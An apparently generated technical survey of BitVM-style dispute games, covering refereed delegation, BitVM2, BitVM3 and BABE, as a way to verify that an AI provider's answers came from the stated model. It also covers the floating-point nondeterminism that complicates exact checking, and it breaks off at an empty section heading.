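# BitVM-style dispute games as a way to check neural network inference without trusting the operator

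## Checking a computation through a dispute between two parties

Most people who use a large language model use it on someone else's computers. From the returned text alone, they cannot tell which model produced it, whether the machine used the full-precision weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a coarser copy, or whether their prompt reached the model unchanged. A dispute game is one way to check. The operator runs the computation and states its result. A challenger reruns it and objects if the result is wrong. The two then narrow their disagreement to one small step, which a trusted referee with little computing power can check. Linus (2023) showed in *BitVM* how to play such a game on Bitcoin, a payment network whose scripting language is far too limited to run a large program. It is an open question whether the same design can confirm that an AI system's answer came from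 the stated model and input.

The worry that an operator may run a different model from the one promised has some basis. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider may substitute a smaller model of the same family, such as one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the questions in the MedQA medical benchmark correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and these findings cover three resellers, not the official providers. A pass also applies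 only to the period of the test, since a reseller can change models afterward.

Providers that serve the same named model can return different answers even when none of them is trying to cheat. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared such providers, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level routines that each provider runs on its chips. A model's name therefore does not fully specify the computation, and an exact check requires fixing the weights, the precision and often the software first. They also point out that a gateway may swap the model on only a fraction of requests. Statistical tests need many queries to detect this, whereas a dispute game checks the specific answer the user received.

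### Inference as a graph of tensor operations

To dispute a computation step by step, the parties need an agreed list of steps. A neural network is a graph whose nodes are tensor operations, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two arrays of numbers, and whose edges show which result feeds which operation. The graph has no loops, so the parties can list its operations in a fixed order, with each operation after the ones it depends on. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a dispute system for neural networks, describes models in this form.

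A language model runs the graph once for each token, or piece of a word, that it generates. The graph takes in the text so far and gives a score to every possible next token. The program then picks one and appends it to the text. If the pick involves chance, the operator can make it repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator. A whole answer is then one long list of tensor operations. For example, running a graph of 1,000 operations to generate 500 tokens takes 500,000 steps.

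The designer chooses how small to make each step. A single matrix multiplication in a large model is a lot of work, and the designer can break it into individual multiplications and additions or into processor instructions. Smaller steps make the list longer but the referee's job easier.

### Commitments, Merkle roots and execution traces

The parties must also be unable to change their claims partway through, and hash functions ensure this. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Anyone can compute this string, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. An operator that publishes the hash of a file therefore commits to the file's contents. It can keep them private at first, but it cannot substitute different contents later.

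A Merkle tree does the same for a large collection. The operator hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To show that an item belongs to the collection, the operator hands over the item and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recomputes the path up to the root. For a collection of eight items, the operator hands over three hashes. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), another dispute system for neural networks, keeps the memory of a simulated computer in a tree of 27 levels with 32 bytes at each leaf. The tree covers four gigabytes, and 27 hashes are enough to prove what any one leaf holds.

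Yao and colleagues bind an operator to a complete inference with a single hash:

C = H(W ‖ G ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ m)

Here H is SHA-256 and the bars denote concatenation. W is the Merkle root of the weights, G is the Merkle root of the graph, x is the input, y is the output, and m records details such as the device type, the number format and the time allowed for objections. Changing one weight would change W and therefore C. The commitment fixes exactly what the operator has claimed, so that the claim can be disputed, but it does not show that y is the right output for x.

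An execution trace is the sequence of states S0, S1, S2 and so on that a computation passes through. Each state contains everything needed to compute the next one by a fixed rule. Conway and colleagues represent each state by its Merkle root, so two parties can check whether gigabytes of memory match by comparing two short strings.

### Refereed delegation

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) asked how a weak client could delegate a computation to several powerful servers without trusting any particular one. Their method uses the fact that if two servers agree on the starting state but disagree on the final state, there must be a step that both begin from the same state and leave in different states. At least one of them got that step wrong. The client can referee the dispute by finding that step and running only that step itself.

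The client searches by bisection. It asks both servers to commit to their state halfway through the computation. If the commitments match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The client then repeats this on the half that contains the disagreement, so the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. The only cryptography the method needs is a collision-resistant hash function. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the approach its usual name and describes Quin, a prototype that applied it to ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

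Under refereed delegation, the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and it doesn't need to know which one. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) used this idea to let small clients outsource computations over the whole Bitcoin ledger, and it emphasizes the difference from a majority vote. If four out of five servers collude on the same false answer, a majority vote accepts it. With refereed delegation, the fifth server can beat each of them in turn because only it can justify every step of its computation. The guarantee fails if no server is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which applied refereed delegation to neural networks, notes that the referee would then still expose all the liars but one and accept the last one's false answer.

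The guarantee also has conditions, and each of them returns when the computation is a neural network.

- The computation must be deterministic. Two honest parties have to reach the same state, bit for bit, or the game will convict one of them. Neural networks do not meet this condition by default, because chips round numbers in different orders.
- The data must be available. The challenger needs the weights and the input to rerun the computation at all, and the referee needs whatever the disputed step reads. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, who trace the idea of competing provers back to 1988, observe that the known protocols suit fully specified computations whose inputs the referee can read in full. An outsider therefore cannot challenge a model whose weights the owner keeps secret.
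- Someone must enforce deadlines. A party that is about to lose would otherwise stop replying. The usual rule is that whoever misses a deadline loses, which in turn requires that honest replies reach the referee on time.

### An example with eight steps

Suppose a computation takes eight steps, from state S0 to state S8. The operator does the first five correctly, falsifies the step from S5 to S6, and carries on from the false state, so its S6, S7 and S8 are all wrong. The challenger has run the same computation honestly and sees that its own S8 has a different hash from the operator's. Both accept S0, which contains the agreed weights and input.

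| Round | Last agreed state | First disputed state | State they compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S0 | S8 | S4 | Same hash |
| 2 | S4 | S8 | S6 | Different hashes |
| 3 | S4 | S6 | S5 | Same hash |

After three rounds the parties agree on S5 and disagree on S6, so only step 6 is in dispute. The referee needs the parts of S5 that step 6 reads and the Merkle paths that link them to the agreed root. It runs the step, finds that the result doesn't match the operator's root for S6, and rules against the operator.

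The operator gains nothing by lying during the search. If it sends a false hash for S4 in the first round, the search moves into the first half and ends at another step it cannot justify. If it sends the true hash for S6 in the second round, the parties agree up to S6 and the search moves to steps 7 and 8, one of which must turn a true state into a false one. Any path from a true start to a false end contains at least one false step, and halving always finds one. For the same reason, a malicious challenger can prolong the search but cannot defeat an honest operator, because the referee will confirm whichever step the search ends on.

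Each further round doubles the length of computation the parties can handle. The 500,000 steps of the earlier illustration would take 19 rounds. The parties can reduce that number by comparing several states at a time. With 100 evenly spaced states in each round, three rounds would be enough, but the parties would have to send more hashes. Arun and colleagues drop halving to reduce the number of rounds. Their referee compares a whole list of hashes at once, first to find the inference step where the parties disagree and then to find the tensor operation within it. Running that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

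Some operations can be checked with a shortcut. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes one for matrix multiplication, the most common heavy operation in a neural network. The operator claims that A times B equals C. The challenger names one entry of C that it considers wrong and posts its own running total for that entry, term by term. To defend itself, the operator must point to a step where the running total goes wrong. The referee checks that step with one multiplication and one addition, whereas multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in full takes about 69 billion multiplications.

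### What an optimistic system changes

Under refereed delegation, at least two servers do all the work on every request, even when nobody cheats. In an optimistic system, one operator runs the computation, posts the result with a commitment, and puts down a deposit. The result becomes final if nobody objects within a fixed period, called the challenge window. If a challenger objects in time, it also puts down a deposit, and the bisection begins.

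An optimistic system saves computation by removing the requirement that somebody recompute every answer. The saving is limited because a challenger can only know that a result is wrong by recomputing it, and Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have computing power comparable to the operator's. An accepted answer also means something different than in refereed delegation, where the client has compared two results. In an optimistic system, a result may become final because several parties checked it and found it correct or because nobody checked it, and the record is the same in both cases. The deposits only partly solve the problem of giving parties an incentive to check.

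In such a dispute, the challenger produces a fraud proof, which shows that a particular claim is false and exists only if someone objects. The main alternative is a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that the operator attaches to every claim to show that it is true. A SNARK is a validity proof that is short and quick to check. With a validity proof, the user needs no challenger, deposit or challenge window, but the operator must do the extra work of proving every answer, including the great majority that nobody would have disputed. Conway and colleagues describe the contrast as one between economic and cryptographic security, since a fraud-proof system depends on someone having a reason to check. They add that generating a validity proof also causes a delay, which for a large model can be longer than the challenge window. The comparison changes as proving requires less computation, but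 fraud proofs still depend on a challenger.

### From Truebit to BitVM

Teutsch and Reitwießner brought the game to blockchains with a system called Truebit. They came up with the idea independently, and they credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with having it first. Their referee was Ethereum, a blockchain that can run small programs known as smart contracts. Every machine that maintains Ethereum repeats every step of those programs, so the network, they wrote, offers no more computing power than a typical smartphone. It still suits the role because it is public and hard to corrupt, and the game needs only a weak referee. They did not assume that an honest party would always turn up to check, so they designed payments to attract one. Two of their warnings apply to any later system of this kind. A false result can stand if the people who run the base layer, the blockchain that acts as referee,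 keep a challenge out of the record. A cheat might also find false states whose Merkle roots match the true ones if the hashes are too short.

*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) built the optimistic version around a simulated computer, so that bisection ends at a single instruction. A named group of managers watches over each program, and one honest manager is enough to keep out a false result. The loser of a dispute forfeits its deposit, half to the winner and half to the blockchain's miners. Even if a claim survives a challenge, Arbitrum does not accept it, and the operator has to post it again. Otherwise a cheat could get a false claim accepted by having a confederate challenge it and lose on purpose. Arbitrum grew into an optimistic rollup, a system that processes transactions away from a blockchain and posts only the results there. *BoLD* (2024), a later protocol for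 such systems, handles several competing claims at once, each backed by a deposit.

Linus announced BitVM on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list on 9 October 2023 and compared it to optimistic rollups. The parties compute privately, and Bitcoin checks a piece of the work only if they disagree. His first version allowed only two parties, who had to sign their possible moves in advance. Later dispute games for neural networks have mostly used a referee that is easier to work with. The prototype of Yao and colleagues uses an Ethereum test network, and Arun and colleagues let the client or a smart contract act as referee. Bitcoin has no smart contract that could track a dispute as it narrows and rerun the last instruction, so Linus had to build the game from signatures, hashes and time limits.

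## How BitVM settles disputes on Bitcoin

Every bitcoin is locked by a small program that sets the conditions for spending it. To spend the coin, someone submits a transaction with data that makes the program return true. Bitcoin Script, the language of these programs, can check a signature, check that some data has a given hash, block a payment until a certain time, and do simple arithmetic on numbers of up to 32 bits. According to *BitVMX* (Lerner, Amela and colleagues, 2024), Script has no instruction for joining two strings, and it cannot read the transaction it belongs to or pass a value to a later one. It also has no loops, and a Bitcoin block holds at most 4 MB, which limits the length of any program.

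These gaps make Bitcoin less able than Ethereum to settle disputes. It cannot store the progress of a search, and it has no direct way to recompute a Merkle path because it cannot join two hashes. In BitVM, the parties record the search's progress themselves by revealing secrets and using transactions they signed before the game began.

### A commitment to one bit

For each bit, the operator picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. It reveals the first secret to set the bit to 0, or the second to set it to 1. A script that contains both hashes accepts either secret and turns it into the matching bit. The same two hashes can appear in many scripts, so a bit the operator sets in one transaction keeps its value in the next. The idea goes back to a signature scheme Leslie Lamport described in 1979, in which the signer reveals one of two secrets for each bit of the message.

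An operator could still reveal both secrets and so give the same bit two values, which Linus calls equivocation. His rules let the challenger take the operator's deposit by showing both secrets, so only the risk of losing that deposit holds the operator to one value. If the operator reveals neither secret by the deadline, a time lock also lets the challenger take the deposit.

### One gate with values

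The 2023 design represents a program as a circuit of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any circuit from this one gate. The script for a gate contains three bit commitments, A and B for the inputs and C for the output. The operator reveals one secret for each commitment, and the script succeeds only if A NAND B equals C.

Suppose the operator has already revealed A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1, although the output C should be 0. The challenger then forces the operator to run the script for this gate.

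| Values the operator reveals for A, B, C | Does the script succeed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | No, because 1 NAND 1 is 0 | The operator misses the deadline and loses its deposit |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Both secrets for C are public, and the challenger takes the deposit |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | Both secrets for A are public, and the challenger takes the deposit |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Both secrets for B are public, and the challenger takes the deposit |

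An honest operator would have revealed C = 0 from the start and could run the script safely with 1, 1, 0.

### Finding the bad gate

Linus gives every gate its own script and puts all the scripts in one Taproot tree. Taproot, which Bitcoin adopted in 2021, lets an address commit to a Merkle tree of scripts. Whoever spends from the address reveals only the script they use and its path to the root, so a dispute puts only a few scripts on the blockchain, even if the tree has a billion.

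The challenger chooses which gate the operator must run. Each script also contains the hash of a secret that only the challenger knows, so the operator cannot run a gate until the challenger reveals the secret for it. The operator must then run that gate before a deadline. Both parties sign the full sequence of challenges and responses before they put down their deposits, so neither can send the money elsewhere later. If they agree on the result, they settle with a joint signature, and the blockchain contains no trace of the computation.

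Towns (2023), in a reply to Linus on the mailing list, traced a false claim through Linus's four-input example circuit. The operator claims that the circuit outputs 1 when A, B, C and D are all 1. The last gate computes L NAND D, and since D is 1, L has to be 0. L is J NAND A, so J has to be 1. J is H NAND I, so H or I has to be 0, and the operator picks I. I is G NAND B, so G has to be 1. But G is A NAND C, and A and C are both 1, so G is 0. At this fifth gate, any answer the operator gives contradicts an earlier one.

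Going back gate by gate would take too long in a large circuit. Where the path does not branch, the challenger can use binary search instead, and Towns estimated that a billion-gate circuit would need about 100 transactions. *Bridging Bitcoin to Second Layers via BITVM2* (Woll, Aumayr and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that the original BitVM needs three transactions when nobody objects. A dispute takes 79 consecutive transactions and costs about 0.007 BTC. If each transaction waits for its own block, at about ten minutes a block, the dispute lasts at least 13 hours.

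The design has two serious limits. Only the two parties to the setup can take part in a dispute, so the challenger has to stay online to catch a false claim. The setup also requires a lot of data, because the parties must exchange two hashes for every gate and further hashes for the challenges in every round. Towns calculated that 20 GB of setup data would be enough for only about 24 million gates, far fewer than a large neural network would need.

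Linus expected to save space by putting more work in each script, such as adding two 32-bit numbers. Towns doubted that this would help. The operator must commit to a number in a way that lets others prove it if the operator later gives a different one. Using a separate hash for every possible value would take more than four billion hashes for a single 32-bit number. Committing to each bit separately avoids this but makes the data bulky, a problem that later versions of BitVM have had to deal with.

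### BitVMX and the search over a processor's trace

One way to get rid of the gates is to simulate a processor, as Arbitrum does. An intermediate version, BitVM1, did this with Merkle trees for the memory and the execution trace. According to Lerner and colleagues, its developers paused that work in favour of BitVM2. Lerner and colleagues kept the processor in BitVMX but replaced the Merkle trees with a chain of hashes:

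Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ)

Here h is a hash function, and tᵢ records what step i wrote, where it wrote it, and which instruction comes next. Each hash depends on every step before it, so two parties with the same hash at step 1,000 agree on all 1,000 steps. If their hashes differ, their records first differ at or before that step. Comparing hashes at several steps in each round reduces the number of transactions.

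Once the search has narrowed the dispute to a single step, the challenger must still show what is wrong with that step. The operator may have done the arithmetic correctly on a value that was never in memory. BitVMX therefore labels every word of memory with the number of the step that last wrote it, and the challenger can refute a false read by pointing to that write. To link a reply to its challenge, the replying party must copy the other's signed message into its own transaction and sign it together with the reply. This creates a record of the exchange on Bitcoin that neither party can alter.

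BitVMX's strength is that it accepts any program that a compiler can translate for a standard processor such as RISC-V, including inference code. The parties dispute the program itself, so nobody has to produce a cryptographic proof. They must still sign the possible moves in advance. Lerner and colleagues say the protocol can include several challengers, one of whom must be honest, but an outsider cannot join later.

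### BitVM2 and the dispute over a proof

BitVM2, by Linus (Robin Linus Woll in the USENIX paper) and his co-authors, lets anyone challenge and removes the search. It does this by having the operator produce a SNARK, a proof that it ran the program correctly. Bitcoin then only has to check the SNARK's verifier, the short program that accepts or rejects the proof. The verifier stays about the same size however long the original computation was.

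Even so, the verifier is far too large for Bitcoin. The verifier for Groth16, a widely used SNARK, takes up about 900 MB in Bitcoin Script. Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *BABE* that this would fill 225 blocks. The BitVM project had early on guessed 20 MB. Woll and colleagues split the verifier f into chunks f₁ to fₖ, each small enough for one transaction. The operator runs the chunks in order on its own computer, starting from an input z₀ that contains the proof. Each chunk's output is the next chunk's input, so zᵢ = fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁). A dispute has up to four transactions.

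1. **Claim.** The operator states that it has a valid proof and stakes a deposit. If nobody objects within the challenge window, it gets the deposit back along with any money that depended on the claim.
2. **Challenge.** Anyone can object by paying a sum that covers the operator's cost for the next transaction.
3. **Assert.** The operator publishes all the intermediate results z₀ to zₖ, each with a Lamport signature.
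4. **Disprove.** Anyone can run the chunks, find one whose published result is wrong, and have Bitcoin run that chunk. If the result differs from the operator's, the operator loses its deposit.

The operator reveals the whole trace at once, so the challenger can go straight to the error without bisection. This is possible only because the verifier's trace is short. The implementation by Woll and colleagues has 379 Disprove scripts, whereas generating the 500-token answer described earlier takes 500,000 tensor operations. A challenger cannot invent a false result and blame an honest operator for it, because a Disprove transaction must include the operator's Lamport signatures on both the input and the output of the chunk.

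In a BitVM2 dispute over an AI system's answer, Bitcoin would check a piece of the arithmetic that verifies a SNARK proof about the neural network, rather than a step of the network itself. The guarantee therefore also depends on the SNARK, and Woll and colleagues assume in their security theorem that nobody can make a valid proof of a false statement. The operator must also be able to prove the inference, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. However, Garg and colleagues note that such protocols can skip the proof when the challenger can confirm the claim independently. If the challenger did this by rerunning the model, the operator would need a proof only for a disputed answer.

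### Deposits and measured costs

The payments in BitVM2 have to discourage both false claims and false challenges. When an operator loses, the protocol destroys part of its deposit and pays the rest to whoever disproved the claim. Woll and colleagues explain that destroying part of the deposit makes it costly for an operator to disprove its own false claim. If the winner received the whole deposit, a dishonest operator could post a false claim, wait for someone to pay for a challenge, and then disprove the claim itself, recovering the full deposit and keeping the challenger's payment.

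A challenger must pay before the operator has to publish anything. Otherwise, challengers could force honest operators to publish one expensive Assert transaction after another. The payment may be too large for one person, so the protocol lets several people contribute to the same challenge.

On 3 June 2025, the company Babylon ran a complete dispute on Bitcoin's main network as an experiment, from Claim to the largest Disprove. The four transactions took 42 blocks, or 7 hours and 36 minutes, and cost 0.149 BTC, then about $16,000. The Assert transaction cost 0.039 BTC and the Disprove transaction 0.110 BTC. The experiment shows how quickly the transactions can enter blocks, but not how long a dispute would take if two hostile parties each used all the time the rules allow.

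BitVM2 needs four transactions where the original BitVM needed 79, but the dispute costs about 21 times as much because the data is large. A Lamport signature uses 256 bits for every bit it signs, and the Disprove scripts range from about 500 kB to 3.99 MB. Without a dispute, the cost is about $53, and Woll and colleagues describe a change that would reduce it to $1.66.

They also estimate that each operator needs to set aside roughly 2 BTC to pay for a 4 MB Disprove transaction when fees are high. This appears too high. Bitcoin charges by the virtual byte, and the data that fills a Disprove transaction counts for only a quarter of its actual size. The Disprove transaction in the June test cost 0.110 BTC at a rate that Garg and colleagues put at 11 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per virtual byte, which implies a size of one million virtual bytes, not four million. At the 50 satoshis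 per virtual byte that Woll and colleagues assume, it would cost about 0.5 BTC.

Bitcoin's ordinary network does not pass on transactions above 400 kB, whatever the fee. Assert and Disprove both exceed that limit, so their senders have to deliver them directly to a miner. Some mining pools accept such transactions through public services, and Blockworks' *BitVM enters the ‘implementation’ stage* reports that the bridge developer Bitlayer made agreements with three pools. A challenger who finds the error in time could still miss the deadline without access to a willing miner.

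### The signer committee

BitVM2 must ensure that the deposit can go only where the rules allow, but Bitcoin has no covenants, which are conditions on how later transactions may spend a coin. Without them, an operator could write its own Assert transaction for a program that accepts any proof.

A committee of signers restricts how the coins can be spent. During setup, each signer creates a new key, signs exactly the transactions that the protocol allows, and then deletes the key. Moving the coins requires every signer's signature, so one deleted key is enough to rule out any other transaction. The signers can steal the coins only if they all keep their keys and collude. Safety therefore requires one honest signer out of n, whereas a common bridge design requires an honest majority. Setup is more fragile, because every signer must take part and any one of them can block it.

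The honest signer has to act only once, but an honest challenger must be watching whenever someone makes a claim. Woll and colleagues think the committee could grow to more than 100 members. They mention an Ethereum setup ceremony with over 140,000 participants, though it used a different protocol.

The committee also prevents anyone from changing the program or the list of operators after the signers have deleted their keys. It limits how far developers can shrink the transactions too, because splitting the Assert transaction into n smaller ones would require the signers to approve about 2ⁿ payout transactions in advance. Changes to Bitcoin's rules could remove much of this difficulty. Covenants would make the committee unnecessary, and built-in arithmetic on large numbers would reduce the verifier from gigabytes to megabytes.

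### BitVM3 and garbled circuits

In June 2025, Linus announced in *Garbled circuits and BitVM3* that the BitVM Alliance, a group of teams that develop BitVM, was turning to a different technique, garbled circuits. A garbled circuit is an encrypted circuit that someone can run without being able to read it. Its maker replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with random strings called labels. Someone with one label for each input wire can compute the matching output label and no other.

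During setup, the operator makes a garbled circuit of the SNARK verifier and gives it to the challenger. The circuit produces a particular secret if the proof is invalid, and the operator locks its deposit with the hash of that secret. Later, the operator posts its proof on Bitcoin with a Lamport signature. The strings it reveals to sign each bit are also the circuit's input labels, so the challenger can run the circuit on the proof off-chain. If the proof is valid, the challenger learns nothing useful. If it is invalid, the challenger obtains the secret and publishes it to block the operator's claim. Bitcoin only has to check a hash in the challenge.

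This reduces the cost of a dispute to a small fraction of what it is in BitVM2. In *BitVM3*, Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) report a total cost on Bitcoin of about $9, including $0.20 for the challenge transaction. Garg and colleagues give $37.65 for a BitVM3 dispute, at a price of $95,500 per bitcoin and a fee of about 2.2 satoshis per virtual byte.

The first detailed version failed. Linus (2025), in *BitVM3*, built the garbled circuit from the arithmetic of RSA, a common form of public-key encryption. This let the challenger check the circuit's structure gate by gate. A full circuit would have taken about 5 TB, but Linus reduced that to about 1.4 GB by reusing parts of it. The cryptographer Liam Eagen and the company Fairgate then published analyses of a security break, and the paper now carries a retraction notice.

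Developers went back to garbled circuits, which are older and better understood but very large. The circuit for a Groth16 verifier has about 10 billion gates and takes up 42 GiB. The challenger also has to know that the operator made the circuit correctly, since a faulty one might never release the secret. In the standard test, the operator makes many circuits, and the parties open most of them at random for inspection and keep the rest. Garg and colleagues consider a version that keeps 7 of 181 circuits. Cheating succeeds only if all 7 are faulty and the other 174 are sound, a chance of about one in a trillion. The test would take nearly three and a half hours, and the 7 circuits would fill almost 300 GiB.

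### How BABE shrinks the circuit

BABE, a protocol by Garg and colleagues, garbles only one small part of the verification and reverses the roles. During setup, the challenger encrypts a secret so that only someone with a valid proof can decrypt it, a method called witness encryption. If the challenger later disputes a claim, the operator has to reveal the secret. An operator with a false claim cannot decrypt it and loses the dispute.

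Efficient witness encryption exists only for certain simple equations, and the Groth16 check is slightly too complicated. It has the form

e(π₁, π₂) + e(π₃, x₁) = x₂

where π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the three parts of the proof, x₁ and x₂ encode the statement, and e is a pairing, which acts like multiplication on points of an elliptic curve. The difficulty is the first term, which multiplies two unknown parts of the proof. If π₁ is public, the equation becomes linear in the other two, and the known method works. BABE therefore has the operator post π₁ on Bitcoin when it makes its claim.

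To decrypt the secret, the operator also needs the product r·π₁, where r is a random number that the challenger must keep hidden. A garbled circuit with r built in computes this product without revealing r. This single multiplication is far simpler than a full Groth16 check, as measurements by Garg and colleagues show.

| | BitVM2 | BitVM3 | BABE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a dispute on Bitcoin | $14,211 | $37.65 | $37.82 |
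| Time to set up one circuit | No circuit | 353.7 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Time to run it in a dispute | No circuit | 352.1 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Storage for one circuit | No circuit | 40.5 GiB | 22.2 MiB |

These figures assume that both parties behave honestly during setup. Protecting against a dishonest setup requires an additional test. With 181 circuits, this test takes BABE 9 seconds and BitVM3 nearly three and a half hours. The basic version also requires the parties to post a separate set of labels on Bitcoin for every circuit they keep, which increases the fees. An additional proof can reduce this to one set, but generating it takes about 12 minutes when the parties keep four circuits.

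BABE is somewhat less open than BitVM2. Only the party that made a circuit has the labels needed to start a dispute, so the challengers must take part in the setup. Garg and colleagues say the protocol can include several challengers and remains sound if one is honest. *SoK*, Chen's (2025) survey of garbled-circuit designs, distinguishes this reverse arrangement from the standard one, in which the operator makes the circuit. For an AI service, the choice would determine whether any user could dispute an answer or only the challengers named at the start.

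The designs are still changing quickly. In August 2026, Sergeevitch, Staniec and colleagues, in *Non-Interactive Translation of Winternitz Signatures to Lamport Signatures via Secret Sharing*, replaced BABE's signatures on Bitcoin with a more compact kind. This cut the total script size by more than a factor of three and brought the dispute transactions under the ordinary network's size limit, so a challenger would no longer need to contact a miner. Security analysis has lagged behind. Futoransky, Barbàra and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRAPGC-DV* that the earlier garbled-circuit designs lack a formal analysis of whether they stay secure when combined with other protocols. The retraction in 2025 shows why these designs need such an analysis before anyone stakes large sums on them.

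### Live bridges and real disputes

Developers have so far used BitVM mainly for bridges, which let people use bitcoin on other blockchains. A user locks coins on Bitcoin and receives equivalent tokens elsewhere. To get bitcoin back, the user destroys the tokens, and an operator pays the user from its own funds. The operator then claims the locked coins, and a challenger can object if the tokens still exist or the operator never paid. The facts in dispute are records on two blockchains, which a challenger can look up far more easily than it can rerun a large language model. A bridge needs at least one honest operator. The BitVM project warns that without one, dishonest operators cannot steal the deposits but can leave them frozen and demand a ransom.

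Bitlayer's bridge went live on Bitcoin's main network in July 2025, as Crowdfund Insider (2025) reported. Citrea, a system that runs transactions outside Bitcoin and settles them there, followed on 27 January 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). Its bridge, Clementine, uses the BitVM2 design. Citrea's *2025 in Review* describes a second version, still at the research stage, that uses garbled circuits. The live bridges launched with the more expensive design while cheaper ones were still in development.

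A live bridge can also differ from the published protocol. In April 2026, *Optimistic payout in BitVM implementations like Citrea*, a post on a Bitcoin developer forum, questioned a shortcut in Clementine that involves the signers in payouts. Signers must keep their keys to approve payouts after the setup, so the bridge depends on at least one of them continuing to refuse to sign a theft, whereas the argument for BitVM2 relies on at least one having deleted its key.

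It is unclear whether any live bridge has had a real dispute. The complete dispute of June 2025 was a test, and the BitVM project runs a public test network where developers can try the Challenge and Disprove transactions. These tests confirm that Bitcoin accepts the transactions and applies the rules. They provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an operator with a large sum to gain, who could wait for high fees or pay miners to leave out a challenge.

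## The case for disputing exact results

A bridge dispute depends on blockchain records, and two honest people who look up the same record get the same bytes. Supporters of exact disputes want neural network inference to work the same way. If every honest run of a model on a given input produces the same bits, a single differing bit shows that somebody made a mistake or lied, and nobody has to argue about how large a difference is acceptable.

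The dispute game also needs exact results because it compares hashes, which show whether two tensors are identical but not how far apart they are. If honest parties always agree exactly, the full guarantee of refereed delegation applies, and one honest party is enough to ensure that the correct result is accepted.

Requiring an exact match also prevents a cheating operator from blaming discrepancies on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers an operator that cheats only where it is unlikely to get caught. If auditors have to accept approximate matches, such an operator can use the rounding excuse to hide messages in its outputs or run unreported work alongside the reported requests.

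Ordinary inference software doesn't produce the same bits every time. The strength of the case therefore depends on how much extra work it takes to make the results reproducible, and on how many kinds of hardware the parties can still use.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The chip rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

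(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect 10²⁰ and disappears in the rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Thinking Machines, an AI company, took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, is fast because it divides such work among many cores. The kernel, the routine that carries out a tensor operation on the chip, determines how to divide the work. The usual kernels combine their partial sums in a set order, so a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same bits each time. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is rarely the reason results vary, though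 many people assume it is.

Batching is the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels divide the sums differently depending on the number of requests. A user's answer can therefore change with how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

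Tiny rounding differences can change a model's text because two candidates for the next token are sometimes almost equally likely. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1% of them, the best candidate was at most about 10% likelier than the runner-up. Moving to another type of GPU typically changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text and the answers diverge. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Greater precision reduces rounding noise, and the number of changed tokens falls in proportion but never reaches zero.

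Hardware affects rounding as well as the order of additions. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called tensor cores, which round intermediate sums in undocumented ways that differ between generations. Cankaya found that the circuits for exponentials and square roots also deviate slightly from correct rounding. Software can also change results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies the number of GPUs as another cause of differing results.

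Even the input can change unnoticed. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a challenger who reruns a request on a later date gives the model a different prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that this change alone could cause up to 37.6% of results to differ when they would otherwise have matched. The operator must therefore commit to the full text the model receives, not just what the user typed.

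### opML's two searches

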